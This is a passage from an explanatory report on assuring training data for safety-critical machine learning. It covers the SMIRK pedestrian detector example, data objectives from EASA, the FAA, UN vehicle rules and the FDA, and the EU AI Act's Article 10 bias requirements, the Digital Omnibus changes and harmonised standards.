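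Developers can also search for missing requirements systematically. SMIRK's reviewers inspected the system requirements individually before meeting to compare notes, and the inspection added two: the detector must find pedestrians whatever their size and whatever their appearance. The developers then used the overlap between the reviewers' findings to estimate how many problems remained undiscovered. If one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The two have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and notice different things. It cannot count problems that all of them tend to overlook, just as agreement between labellers does not reveal errors they all make. The objection therefore still holds in a weaker form, because reviews, tests and field data can shorten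 the list of missing requirements but cannot show that none are left.

A second objection is that specific numbers are hard to justify, such as requiring 1,000 night images rather than 500 or 5,000. Paterson and colleagues list the safety justification of data properties among the open questions for AMLAS. SMIRK's developers, for example, took their 93% accuracy requirement from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that the system could meet it, which does not show that 93% is safe. Another requirement originally allowed SMIRK to miss a pedestrian in more than one frame out of five in at most 1% of sequences, but the test results apply a limit of 3%. With the filter, 2.3% of the verification sequences failed, so SMIRK met the 3% limit but would have failed the original 1% limit.

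Thresholds for the model are easier to defend than thresholds for the data, because engineers can derive them from a tolerable number of accidents, as in the earlier No Entry sign example. For the data, a developer can train the same detector on increasing numbers of night images and see where the miss rate stops falling. If it levels off at 3,000 images, the developer has an empirical reason to require 3,000. If the miss rate is still too high at that point, more images of the same kind are unlikely to fix it. It is best to use a data threshold to decide when to investigate, and the model's errors in each subgroup to decide whether to release the car.

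People who build a safety case want it to succeed, so they may look for evidence that the data are good and stop when they have enough. Hawkins and colleagues try to counter this by asking for verification data that test the model "to breaking point" and are hidden from the developers. Picardi and colleagues give the job to a separate assurance team that looks for difficult and rare cases.

SMIRK also had a separate verification team, led by engineers from one company, while another company led the development of the model. However, the verification data came from the same script and the same 616 scenarios as the development data, so the test was independent in its staff and human figures but hardly in its design. The log of known weaknesses lists distant children and people at the edge of the image but not the construction worker, even though the published counts included the results for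 that figure.

A simple precaution is to write down in advance which results would defeat the claim. SMIRK's team could have agreed that the argument would fail if the system missed any one figure in more than 7% of the images showing it within 50 metres. The miss rate for the worker would have exceeded that limit, and the developers would have had to retrain the filter, restrict the system to roads without roadworks, or explain in the safety case why they were accepting the risk.

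## What aviation, automotive and medical regulators ask for

A company with a finished safety case still has to persuade whoever decides whether the product can be used. Authorities such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decide for aircraft equipment. Many countries have a similar authority for cars, but manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides for medical devices.

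| | Aviation (EU) | Cars (UN rules) | Medical devices (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to show about the data | Completeness, representativeness, accuracy, origin, independent test data | Mostly left to the manufacturer's safety case | Likeness to the intended patients, independent test data, results by subgroup |
| What sets the rigour | How severe a failure would be | The manufacturer's hazard analysis | The device's risk and intended use |
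| Who examines it | EASA | A national approval authority | The FDA |
| Does the text bind? | Guidance and proposals only | The regulations do, the ISO standards do not | Device law does, guidance does not |

Aviation has the most detailed data requirements but hardly any approved products to test them on. The FDA has authorised hundreds of AI devices, but its advice on data is less detailed.

### EASA's data objectives

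EASA sets out its data objectives in a concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Under objective DA-04, the applicant (the company seeking approval) writes requirements for the data's relevance, origin, labelling, accuracy, resolution, completeness, representativeness and protection against corruption. The applicant must also state how independent the training, validation and test sets must be. Objectives DM-01 to DM-07 cover collecting, labelling, preparing and dividing the data, and checking the result against the requirements.

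To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the operating conditions into boxes and counting the examples in each, much like the cells described earlier. It concedes that reliable information about how often each condition occurs is hard to get, and that most assessments need extensive expert judgement. EASA also suggests compressing the data into two or three dimensions, plotting it, and looking for clusters and holes. It expects complete data to fill the plot evenly, but most real approaches follow similar paths, so a dataset that closely matched real flights could look incomplete. The same conflict between representativeness and balance arises in road data.

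For representativeness, the paper lists standard statistical tests, including the chi-squared test, for simple quantities such as altitude or image brightness. Stefani and colleagues found that the chi-squared test flags trivial differences as significant when there are millions of rows. EASA warns that simple quantities may not describe images well enough, because nobody can list every possible background. It therefore also describes a program that estimates the probability that a dataset comes from the intended conditions. The program must give a high probability for data from those conditions and a low one for other data. How much this check shows depends on which outside data the applicant picks. For example, a program that can tell runways from motorways might not detect that a dataset has no snow-covered runways.

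Bias appears in the data objectives mainly as an engineering fault. Applicants look for errors that come from using one camera in development and another in flight, relying on a single source, deleting supposed outliers, or labelling by hand. They then remove "unwanted" bias, a term that leaves open which biases are harmless. A separate ethics objective, ET-04, covers unfairness to people and appears in slides published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. One note in the data objectives also concerns people and calls for diversity among users where it matters, such as a range of accents for a system that understands speech.

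### How severity sets the rigour

Aviation engineers give each function a development assurance level, from A for failures that could be catastrophic to E for those with no effect on safety. The car industry's letters run the opposite way, with D the strictest. EASA expects data requirements to become stricter at higher levels. For example, a low-criticality system might be allowed some overlap between training and test data, but a more critical one would not.

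In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies a similar principle to AI tools. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently verifies all of its output, but it needs qualification if a safety-related activity relies on unverified output. A model that tags images with the weather would seem to need qualification if people checked only a sample of its tags.

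None of this specifies what miss rate an applicant should aim for. Pai notes that the available guidance does not explain how to derive a model's performance requirements from a safety objective. The earlier No Entry sign example shows how many decisions this takes. The safety assessment rates the loss of the warning as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows about once in 1,000 flight hours. Engineers allot missed signs a share of that risk, 4 in 10,000 flights, and halve it because an average flight passes two signs. Pai derives the miss rate per image from the resulting limit of 2 in 10,000 per sign.

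In the same example, the dataset must include plenty of images of signs between 66 and 85 metres away. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second, so reacting and stopping take about 66 metres. Since the detector must work from 85 metres away, it has about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to examine its 12 images.

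EASA also asks for a quantified limit on how much worse a model can perform in use than in development. One textbook version is

gap < √[(*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*]

Here *n* is the number of training examples and δ is the permitted probability that the limit fails. The VC dimension, *d*, measures a type of model's flexibility as the largest number of examples that such models could label in every possible way. If *d* is one million, which is modest for a network that processes images, keeping the gap below ten percentage points requires about 730 million training images. EASA accepts that these limits are often too loose to be useful for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

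Pai's calculation needed only 26,393 images for a much smaller margin, because it concerns one finished model and test images that were not used to build it. But both calculations assume that the images are a random sample of the conditions in use. If no image shows a runway at night, neither result applies to landing at night, however many images there are.

### A runway detector under these objectives

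A camera-based landing system first has to find the runway. LARD, a public dataset released in 2023 for this task, contains mostly synthetic images and some hand-labelled frames from real landing videos. Its generator calculates where the runway's corners should appear in each synthetic image, which avoids human labelling errors. But if a runway's recorded coordinates are wrong, every label it calculates for that runway will be wrong in the same direction.

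An applicant could use the synthetic images for training, because EASA accepts synthetic data to fill gaps. The test set should ideally come from real data, with synthetic images added where appropriate, for instance to show conditions at the limits of what the aircraft can do. LARD's real frames are a start, but the applicant would still have to show that those frames match the aircraft's own camera and the airports and weather where it will land.

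Independence is harder to judge. EASA explains that the test set should share no data point with the training and validation sets. Two approaches to the same runway on different days meet that condition, even though the runway, hills and buildings are identical. A detector could therefore memorise the runway, as the mapping models described earlier memorised streets. An applicant who claims that a detector works at unfamiliar airports should keep whole airports out of the training data, which is stricter than EASA's wording.

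If an applicant can't obtain enough images of fog, EASA allows the model to have a narrower operational design domain than the system around it. The model might be approved only for clear weather, while the aircraft continues to land in fog by other means.

In 2022 the FAA released a report on a neural network for runway landing guidance, based on joint research with the Swiss company Daedalean that included flight tests. According to Daedalean, one aim was to find out whether "learning assurance", the process behind EASA's objectives, could meet the FAA's intentions for future certification. EASA had developed that process with Daedalean. The research project assessed the landing system as a backup to other navigation and did not approve a product.

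### What is in force in aviation

The data objectives described so far come from the concept paper's second issue, published in March 2024. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue and took comments until 12 August. Like the second issue, it is guidance, and it adds systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

The rulemaking is at an earlier stage. EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and describes it as a set of detailed specifications written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to the regulatory team at the training company CAE, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal sets general requirements that do not depend on the technology, rather than amending the rules of each sector. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, would apply these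 requirements to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September.

Manufacturers are also waiting for an industry standard, known as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, from a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the August 2025 draft. The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not keep learning in use. It excludes functions above assurance level C. The required evidence depends on the effect a failure would have. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) still called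 the standard "forthcoming" in August 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives June 2027 as the target for supporting material.

Guidance can still become binding for a single product. When existing rules do not fit a new technology, the FAA can set out its position on a project in an "issue paper", and EASA has a similar document. An applicant may therefore face firm data requirements long before a general rule exists.

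The limit at level C excludes systems whose failure could directly cause a fatal crash. Christensen and colleagues describe a way to go further for collision avoidance, where a very large table already holds the correct advice for every point on a grid of situations. Developers train a small network to reproduce the table, compare its answers with every entry, and store the entries it gets wrong in a separate list that the system checks first. The best networks got at least 97% of the entries right, and the list corrected the rest. The guarantee does not cover situations between the grid points, and any error in the original table would remain. Even so, the dataset is complete in a way that a collection of runway photographs cannot be, because nobody can list every possible photograph and its correct answer.

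### No aviation certificate to study yet

Daedalean's traffic detector, which uses cameras to spot other aircraft, was expected to set the first precedent. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (June 2025) reported that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits for approval at level C, with certification expected by the end of that year. In October 2025, AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, reported that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. Other companies therefore had no approved dataset from which to learn how many night images, or how much synthetic data, the authorities would accept.

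The most useful public material may be the questions that authorities plan to ask. EASA suggests asking how an applicant selected, labelled and protected the datasets, whether the data are representative, and how the applicant will detect changes in the data after release. It also suggests that authorities decide what they can review themselves and what needs an independent assessment. This decision is especially important for data, because an authority without access to the images can check only the applicant's description of them.

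### Cars: the safety case carries the data

Rules for cars specify what the vehicle must do and leave most questions about data to the manufacturer. UN Regulation 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, requires the car to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h, but it doesn't specify what the training images must contain. The June 2026 regulation for fully driverless vehicles centres on a safety case, where the manufacturer can use evidence about data to support its argument.

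The ISO standards influence that argument, although they are not legally binding. Regulation 157 requires the people who assess a manufacturer's safety documents to be competent in ISO 26262 and in an early version of ISO 21448. An assessor who knows those standards will expect the manufacturer to follow them or explain what it did instead.

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a car that drives in cities at night. An analysis under ISO 21448 finds that the car could fail to detect children in dark clothes even when every component works. The manufacturer can then use the dataset properties and life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 to specify the images it needs and record how it checked them. That record goes into the safety case along with the results of tests on detecting children at night. If the manufacturer skipped the dataset work but the car still passed every test, performance-based regulation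 might not reveal the omission.

US rules rely even more on performance. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued a rule that requires new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians in daylight and in darkness. A manufacturer whose training data lack night scenes will probably have to collect some to pass, although the rule does not mention training data. With this approach nobody has to justify a number of images, but it protects people only in the conditions that the tests include. In the IIHS tests described earlier, two cars did not slow down for a dummy in reflective strips, which shows how much a change of clothing can matter.

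UN regulators have begun to consider AI more directly. Documents listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Discussion Topic* show that Germany and the UK proposed a working group on AI in March 2025 and that it first met that August. So far, no approval of an automated driving system appears to have come with a public assessment of its training data.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's most detailed advice on data is in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The agency asks manufacturers to explain where their training and test data came from, how they cleaned and labelled them, and how closely the patients in the data resemble those who will use the device. Test data must be independent of the training data. Manufacturers should report performance for subgroups such as sex, age, race and ethnicity, and for different clinical sites and equipment types. The FDA also recommends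 telling users about known gaps, for example in a short standard description called a model card.

FDA guidance is not binding even in its final form, and a manufacturer can meet the law in another way. The underlying legal requirement for evidence is binding, however, and for some products it explicitly covers subgroups. US regulations for software that detects and diagnoses abnormalities in medical images require the test dataset to contain enough cases from "important cohorts" to estimate performance for each of them, with confidence intervals. The examples given of what might define a cohort include other diseases and the way an image was taken, but not sex or ethnicity, so a manufacturer and the FDA have to decide whether those count.

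Companies also retrain models after release. Final FDA guidance from December 2024 describes how a manufacturer can get a plan for future changes approved in advance. The plan has to explain how the company will manage new data and test the changed model. Such plans are well suited to correcting dataset bias. If a model does poorly on images from one type of scanner, the manufacturer can specify beforehand what data it will add and what test results the new version needs to replace the old one.

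### An approval based on a clinical trial

Unlike in aviation, public decisions in medicine show what evidence a regulator accepted. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. The evidence was a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the setting where the device would be used. Among patients whose results could be analysed, the device detected 173 of 198 cases of more than mild disease (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 patients without it (89.5%).

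The FDA accepted a test of the finished device on new patients. Its announcement does not describe the training images. A good result in such a trial is stronger evidence than a well-documented training set, but the trial could still give only imprecise results for small groups. If 50 of the 198 patients with the disease belonged to one ethnic group, the detection rate for that group would have a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points. A true rate ten points below the average could easily be measured as only five points below.

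The authorisation also limited the device to one model of retinal camera, and the FDA advised against using it for pregnant patients and people who had had certain eye treatments. These limits resemble a car's operational design domain but are easier to enforce, because a clinic can ask whether a patient is pregnant. The decision also created a new class of device, with binding conditions that later products of the same kind have to meet, including clinical performance data.

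### How often cleared devices report who was tested

The public record for most devices is much thinner. Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public documents for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the documents reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the studies, 18.4% reported their ages, and 0.9% gave any socioeconomic information. Fewer than half contained detailed results of performance tests.

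These figures describe public summaries, and a manufacturer may have given the FDA more in confidence, so they don't show that the FDA approved hundreds of devices without considering who was tested. But a hospital can't see the confidential file. If most of its patients are over 75, it usually can't tell from the summary whether the device was tested on anyone of that age, and would have to ask the manufacturer or run its own trial.

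STANDING Together, an international project that consulted more than 350 people in 58 countries, published 29 voluntary recommendations in December 2024. Under these recommendations, people who create health datasets should document which groups are in the data, who is missing and why, and which biases are known or likely. Developers who use the data should identify the groups at risk of harm in the setting where their device will be used, compare its performance across those groups, and report any gaps they could not close.

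IEC PAS 63621, an international specification for AI medical devices, was published in 2026. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* describes it as covering data from planning to decommissioning, with requirements for accuracy, completeness, representativeness and traceability. Like its automotive counterpart, ISO/PAS 8800, it does not bind manufacturers by itself. A hospital can make such documents binding by writing them into a purchase contract. For example, it can refuse to buy a device unless the manufacturer reports the age, sex and ethnicity of the patients in its tests.

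## Data bias under the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to look for bias in their datasets, whereas most aviation and medical advice on data is non-binding. A provider is normally the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The requirement does not apply yet because, in July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed it until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

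A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and some kinds of biometric identification. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and an outside body must assess the product. Software that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays will usually qualify under the law on medical devices.

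Article 10 does not apply directly to a car's pedestrian detector, because vehicle law is in Section B of Annex I and most of the Act does not apply directly to products under the laws in that section. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, those laws will "in due course" incorporate matching requirements. The Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B. The data rules for a driverless forklift that brakes for people will therefore come from machinery law, which the Commission must amend in time for August 2028. Carmakers have no such deadline, but Article 10 is the best available guide to what they will eventually have to show.

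### What Article 10 requires

The European Commission's *Article 10* page has the current text, which lists what a provider's data practices must cover. A good audit record would already include much of this list, including design choices, the origin of the data, labelling, cleaning, and whether there are enough data. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. In an X-ray collection, for example, the label "pneumonia" may mean only that a radiologist's report mentioned it, not that the infection was confirmed.

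Article 10 requires providers to examine the data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. A shortage of foggy street images falls under health and safety, because a car trained on them may hit someone in fog. An X-ray model that misses more disease in one ethnic group could fall under all three. Article 10 therefore covers more kinds of bias than definitions that mention only groups of people.

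The Act singles out cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose radiologists tend to accept a model's readings, and the provider trains the next version on their reports. Patients whose pneumonia the model missed are then labelled healthy in the new training data.

A provider that finds such a bias must take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" it. Article 10 does not specify which measures to use, and a provider can mitigate a bias without removing it entirely, so some residual bias can be lawful. The provider must also identify any gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

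The datasets themselves have to meet four criteria, all judged against the system's intended purpose:

- *Relevant.* X-rays of adults are poor evidence for a model that will read children's X-rays, however many there are.
- *Sufficiently representative.* If 30% of pedestrians on the road are out at night and 5% of those in the dataset are, the provider has to explain why that is enough or film more. The Act gives no figure. "Sufficiently" seems to leave room for adding extra examples of rare dangers.
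- *Free of errors, to the best extent possible.* Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* reproduces an explanatory passage of the Act that applies the quality criteria to labels as well. A pedestrian without a box is therefore an error in the data.
- *Complete, to the best extent possible.* No street dataset contains every combination of weather, light and distance. The provider has to show that it has covered the ones that matter for the intended use.

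The Commission's summary at the top of its page leaves out "to the best extent possible" and describes the data as "free of errors". The summary isn't legally binding, but a buyer who copied its wording into a contract would be setting a standard that no large dataset could meet.

The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and must reflect the place and setting of use. A pedestrian detector for Ireland needs images of traffic driving on the left. An X-ray model for emergency departments that use portable machines needs images from such machines.

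A provider may meet the quality criteria with a combination of datasets. This makes sense for a company that trains on X-rays from three hospitals when no single hospital's X-rays are representative. But a loose reading of this rule would also allow the kind of pooling that hid the lack of children in the development data for SMIRK, the simulated braking system. A careful provider would still check each dataset separately.

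The Act and AMLAS use different terms for datasets. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definitions, in which "validation data" are used to tune a model and "testing data" are used to evaluate it independently before it goes on sale. AMLAS's verification data are therefore closest to the Act's testing data. If a high-risk system involves no training, because programmers wrote its rules by hand, Article 10 applies only to the testing data.

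### The problem of sensitive records

To find out whether a pneumonia model misses more cases in one ethnic group, a provider needs to know the ethnicity of the patients in the test data. EU privacy law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), treats ethnic origin and health as "special categories" of personal data and prohibits their use unless an exception applies. The Data Bias Profile, described earlier, also requires such data.

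The problem is smaller for street images, because age and sex are not special categories of personal data. Comparing miss rates for children and adults therefore needs no special exception, although ordinary privacy rules still apply to recognisable people. Labelling wheelchair users is legally more difficult, because the label arguably records health information.

The Act therefore contains its own exception. Providers of high-risk systems may use special categories of data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct the biases covered by Article 10. They still have to comply with the GDPR, and they must meet six further conditions:

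1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job effectively.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for instance by replacing patients' names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the provider documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to them.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
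6. The provider's records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition is probably the hardest to judge. Synthetic X-rays can't show how often a model misses disease in real patients, so a provider can fairly reject them for the final test. Anonymised X-rays are harder to reject. If a hospital can supply X-rays labelled by ethnicity from which nobody could identify a patient, and these are enough to test the model for bias, the provider cannot use the exception.

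Technical standards may not help much here. Davenport (2025), who led the European working group on data standards, explained in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* why the group was not standardising the exception. The exception is a permission, not a requirement, and the group had no earlier work to build on and lacked specific knowledge of the subject. In particular, the group did not know how to standardise "cannot be effectively fulfilled" and "strictly necessary".

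The fourth and fifth conditions protect patients but make an audit harder to repeat. An outside auditor barred from seeing the ethnicity records can still send the provider a script to run and receive the counts. Once the provider has deleted the records, nobody can rerun the script, so the provider should keep it along with the counts and a description of the sample. The provider will also need new sensitive data to check whether the bias has returned after retraining the model.

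The exception lets providers use records, but those records may not exist. If a hospital never recorded its patients' ethnicity, the provider has to find another hospital or ask patients for the information.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Omnibus came into force on 27 July. It moved the exception from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and kept the six conditions the same in substance.

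Paragraph 5 limited the exception to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to the providers and users of all other AI systems and models. A hospital can therefore rely on it to check a purchased X-ray model for bias on its own patients. Moderating text on an online forum is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the provider of a moderation filter can also rely on the exception if it needs writers' ethnicity to check whether the filter wrongly flags African American English. Article 4a allows these organisations to look for bias but does not oblige them to.

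The EU's data protection authorities were worried about this extension and recommended in January 2026 that sensitive data still be used only where strictly necessary, with a clear scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported. The final text requires everyone who uses the exception to meet the strict necessity standard and all six conditions.

The move also changed when providers can start. Article 4a is in a chapter of the Act that already applies, so they can use the exception now to prepare for Article 10. If it had stayed where it was, it would have been postponed along with the duties:

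| High-risk system | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as software that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as X-ray software | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

European Union lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. The rules for X-ray software could still change before 2028. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, and it may limit parts of the Act, including Article 10, for products covered by those laws.

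The rules are looser for systems already on the market. A company that sells the first unit of an X-ray system before August 2028 can keep selling units without meeting Article 10, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Retraining a model to correct a bias might count as a significant change, and the corrected version would then have to meet the full requirements. This could discourage companies from correcting bias in systems they could otherwise keep selling unchanged.

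### Standards and the presumption of conformity

Article 10 doesn't specify how to measure representativeness or how many label errors are too many. The EU leaves such details largely to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, products that conform to it benefit from a "presumption of conformity" with the law.

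If a future standard described a method for comparing the patients in a dataset with those a system will serve, an X-ray company that used the method would be presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard addresses, but no others. The company would not have to defend its choice of method, and an authority that disagreed would have to show what was wrong. A company could use a different method, but it would have to persuade the assessor that the method met the law. In either case, the model's miss rate would still need testing, because the presumption is not evidence of how well the model performs.

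Three documents with similar numbers are easy to confuse ("prEN" marks a draft European standard):

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18283 | Assessing and treating bias in AI systems | Draft dated November 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development |
| EN 18286 | The provider's quality management system | Published by July 2026 |

DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's page on prEN 18283, describes the standard as covering any data used to build or assess a system, as well as bias from choices such as algorithm design. Davenport's outline of a June 2025 version separates methods that reduce a bias from methods that reduce its impact, and treats raw data and labels separately for both. For a pedestrian detector, filming more people at night would reduce the bias, while lowering the braking threshold at night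 would reduce its impact. In the June 2025 version, the chapter on measures of bias was marked "help welcomed".

The draft standard covers bias that the provider and the user do not want, according to their own specification of the system. Article 10 defines the relevant biases by their effects, regardless of what the provider wants. If a company specified a detector for adults only and sold it for city streets, the detector's failure to detect children would be consistent with the specification but would still affect safety. The scope refers to the AI Act, which may be enough to rule out a reading that leaves such bias uncovered, but the standard would be clearer if it used Article 10's test.

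Its companion, prEN 18284, concerns the dataset as a whole. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. The June 2025 outline covered a dataset from planning to retirement and called for "semantic independence" of the test data. This presumably means more than excluding duplicate files. It could rule out testing a detector on the same streets it was trained on, even if the images come from different days.

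EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires a documented quality management system. According to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), the standard helps organisations define responsibilities and document their processes, including those for managing data. A company could follow it, assign someone to audit its night images, and still have too few of them. Once the Official Journal cites the standard, following it can give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, but not with Article 10. ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard for AI, won't give either presumption because, according to ETUC, the standards bodies do not intend it to be harmonised under the Act.

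### Whether standards bodies should decide

CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards organisations, are writing these standards. Davis and Schmidt (2025) argue in *Standardised bias?* that the Act leaves them to settle questions about values as well as technique. One such question is how large a difference in miss rates between ethnic groups is acceptable. Unlike a parliament, a technical committee arguably can't claim a mandate to answer that. If the committee waits for its members to agree, it may never finish, because experts disagree about what bias is and how to correct it.

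Davis and Schmidt also doubt that one standard can be both general and useful. A standard that only requires "appropriate" representativeness adds little to Article 10 for an X-ray company, but a fixed limit that suits X-rays might make no sense for recruitment. They find that ISO/IEC TS 12791, the specification on treating bias that the European bodies adopted in 2024, does not address what bias is.

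The case for standards is partly practical. Lawmakers can't write a test protocol for every kind of system, and amending a law takes longer than revising a standard. Engineers who build and test these systems know which measurements are possible. Companies also gain legal certainty and can use methods that are recognised abroad. Davis and Schmidt acknowledge these advantages and concede that criticising the arrangement is easier than finding a better one within the Act. In January 2025 the Commission tried to address part of the objection by telling CEN and CENELEC to bring in experts on fundamental rights and data protection.

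The speed of drafting standards has since become a second source of conflict. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision under which a draft that passes its public consultation can skip the final vote. Comments from the consultation are then deferred to the next version. The law firm CMS reports that the accelerated drafts include those on datasets and bias. Supporters consider the decision a fair balance between urgency and openness, while critics argue that fewer drafters and shorter procedures weaken consensus.

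The consultation can still stop a draft. EN 18286 did not win enough support in the consultation that ended in January 2026, which drew 1,288 comments. The standard came out about six months later. But if prEN 18283 passed with a badly chosen measure of bias, companies could gain a legal presumption of conformity by using that measure before anyone corrected it.

The legitimacy objection is weaker for safety than for discrimination. Engineers can derive a limit on missed pedestrians from a tolerable number of accidents, and a standard can require them to show the calculation without setting the limit itself. No comparable calculation gives the acceptable difference in miss rates between two ethnic groups when both rates are within the safety limit. Lawmakers or courts are better placed to decide how large that difference may be. A standard can still usefully require providers to measure the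 difference, set their limit for it before they see the results, and justify that limit in writing.

### Who examines the file

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must prepare technical documentation showing that the system complies with the Act. This documentation includes datasheets describing the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data. Only some kinds of system have their documentation read by someone outside the company before the sale.

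For most uses in Annex III (points 2 to 8), including recruitment and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems' compliance through "internal control", according to the text of Article 43 reproduced by activeMind.legal. No outside body has to check the data of a program that ranks job applicants, although authorities can investigate once it is on sale.

Biometric systems, in point 1, face a stricter rule. As the German technical association VDE explains, their providers may use internal control if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards or the common specifications that the Commission issues as a substitute. Otherwise a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved, has to examine the system.

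Products under Section A of Annex I follow the procedure in their own product law. If X-ray software needs assessment by a notified body as a medical device, that body will check its data in the same assessment. The notified body may examine the training, validation and testing datasets where its task requires it, and can run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. If the training data fail to meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the model before applying again. The Act does not specify how to reconcile this access with the rule that no other party may see sensitive data used to detect bias.

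Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. For a high-risk AI product, the Omnibus allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's technical requirements, including those on data. Manufacturers therefore cannot avoid the assessment this way until standards or specifications exist for the data requirements in Article 10.

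A substantial modification after release requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. The FDA approves similar change plans.
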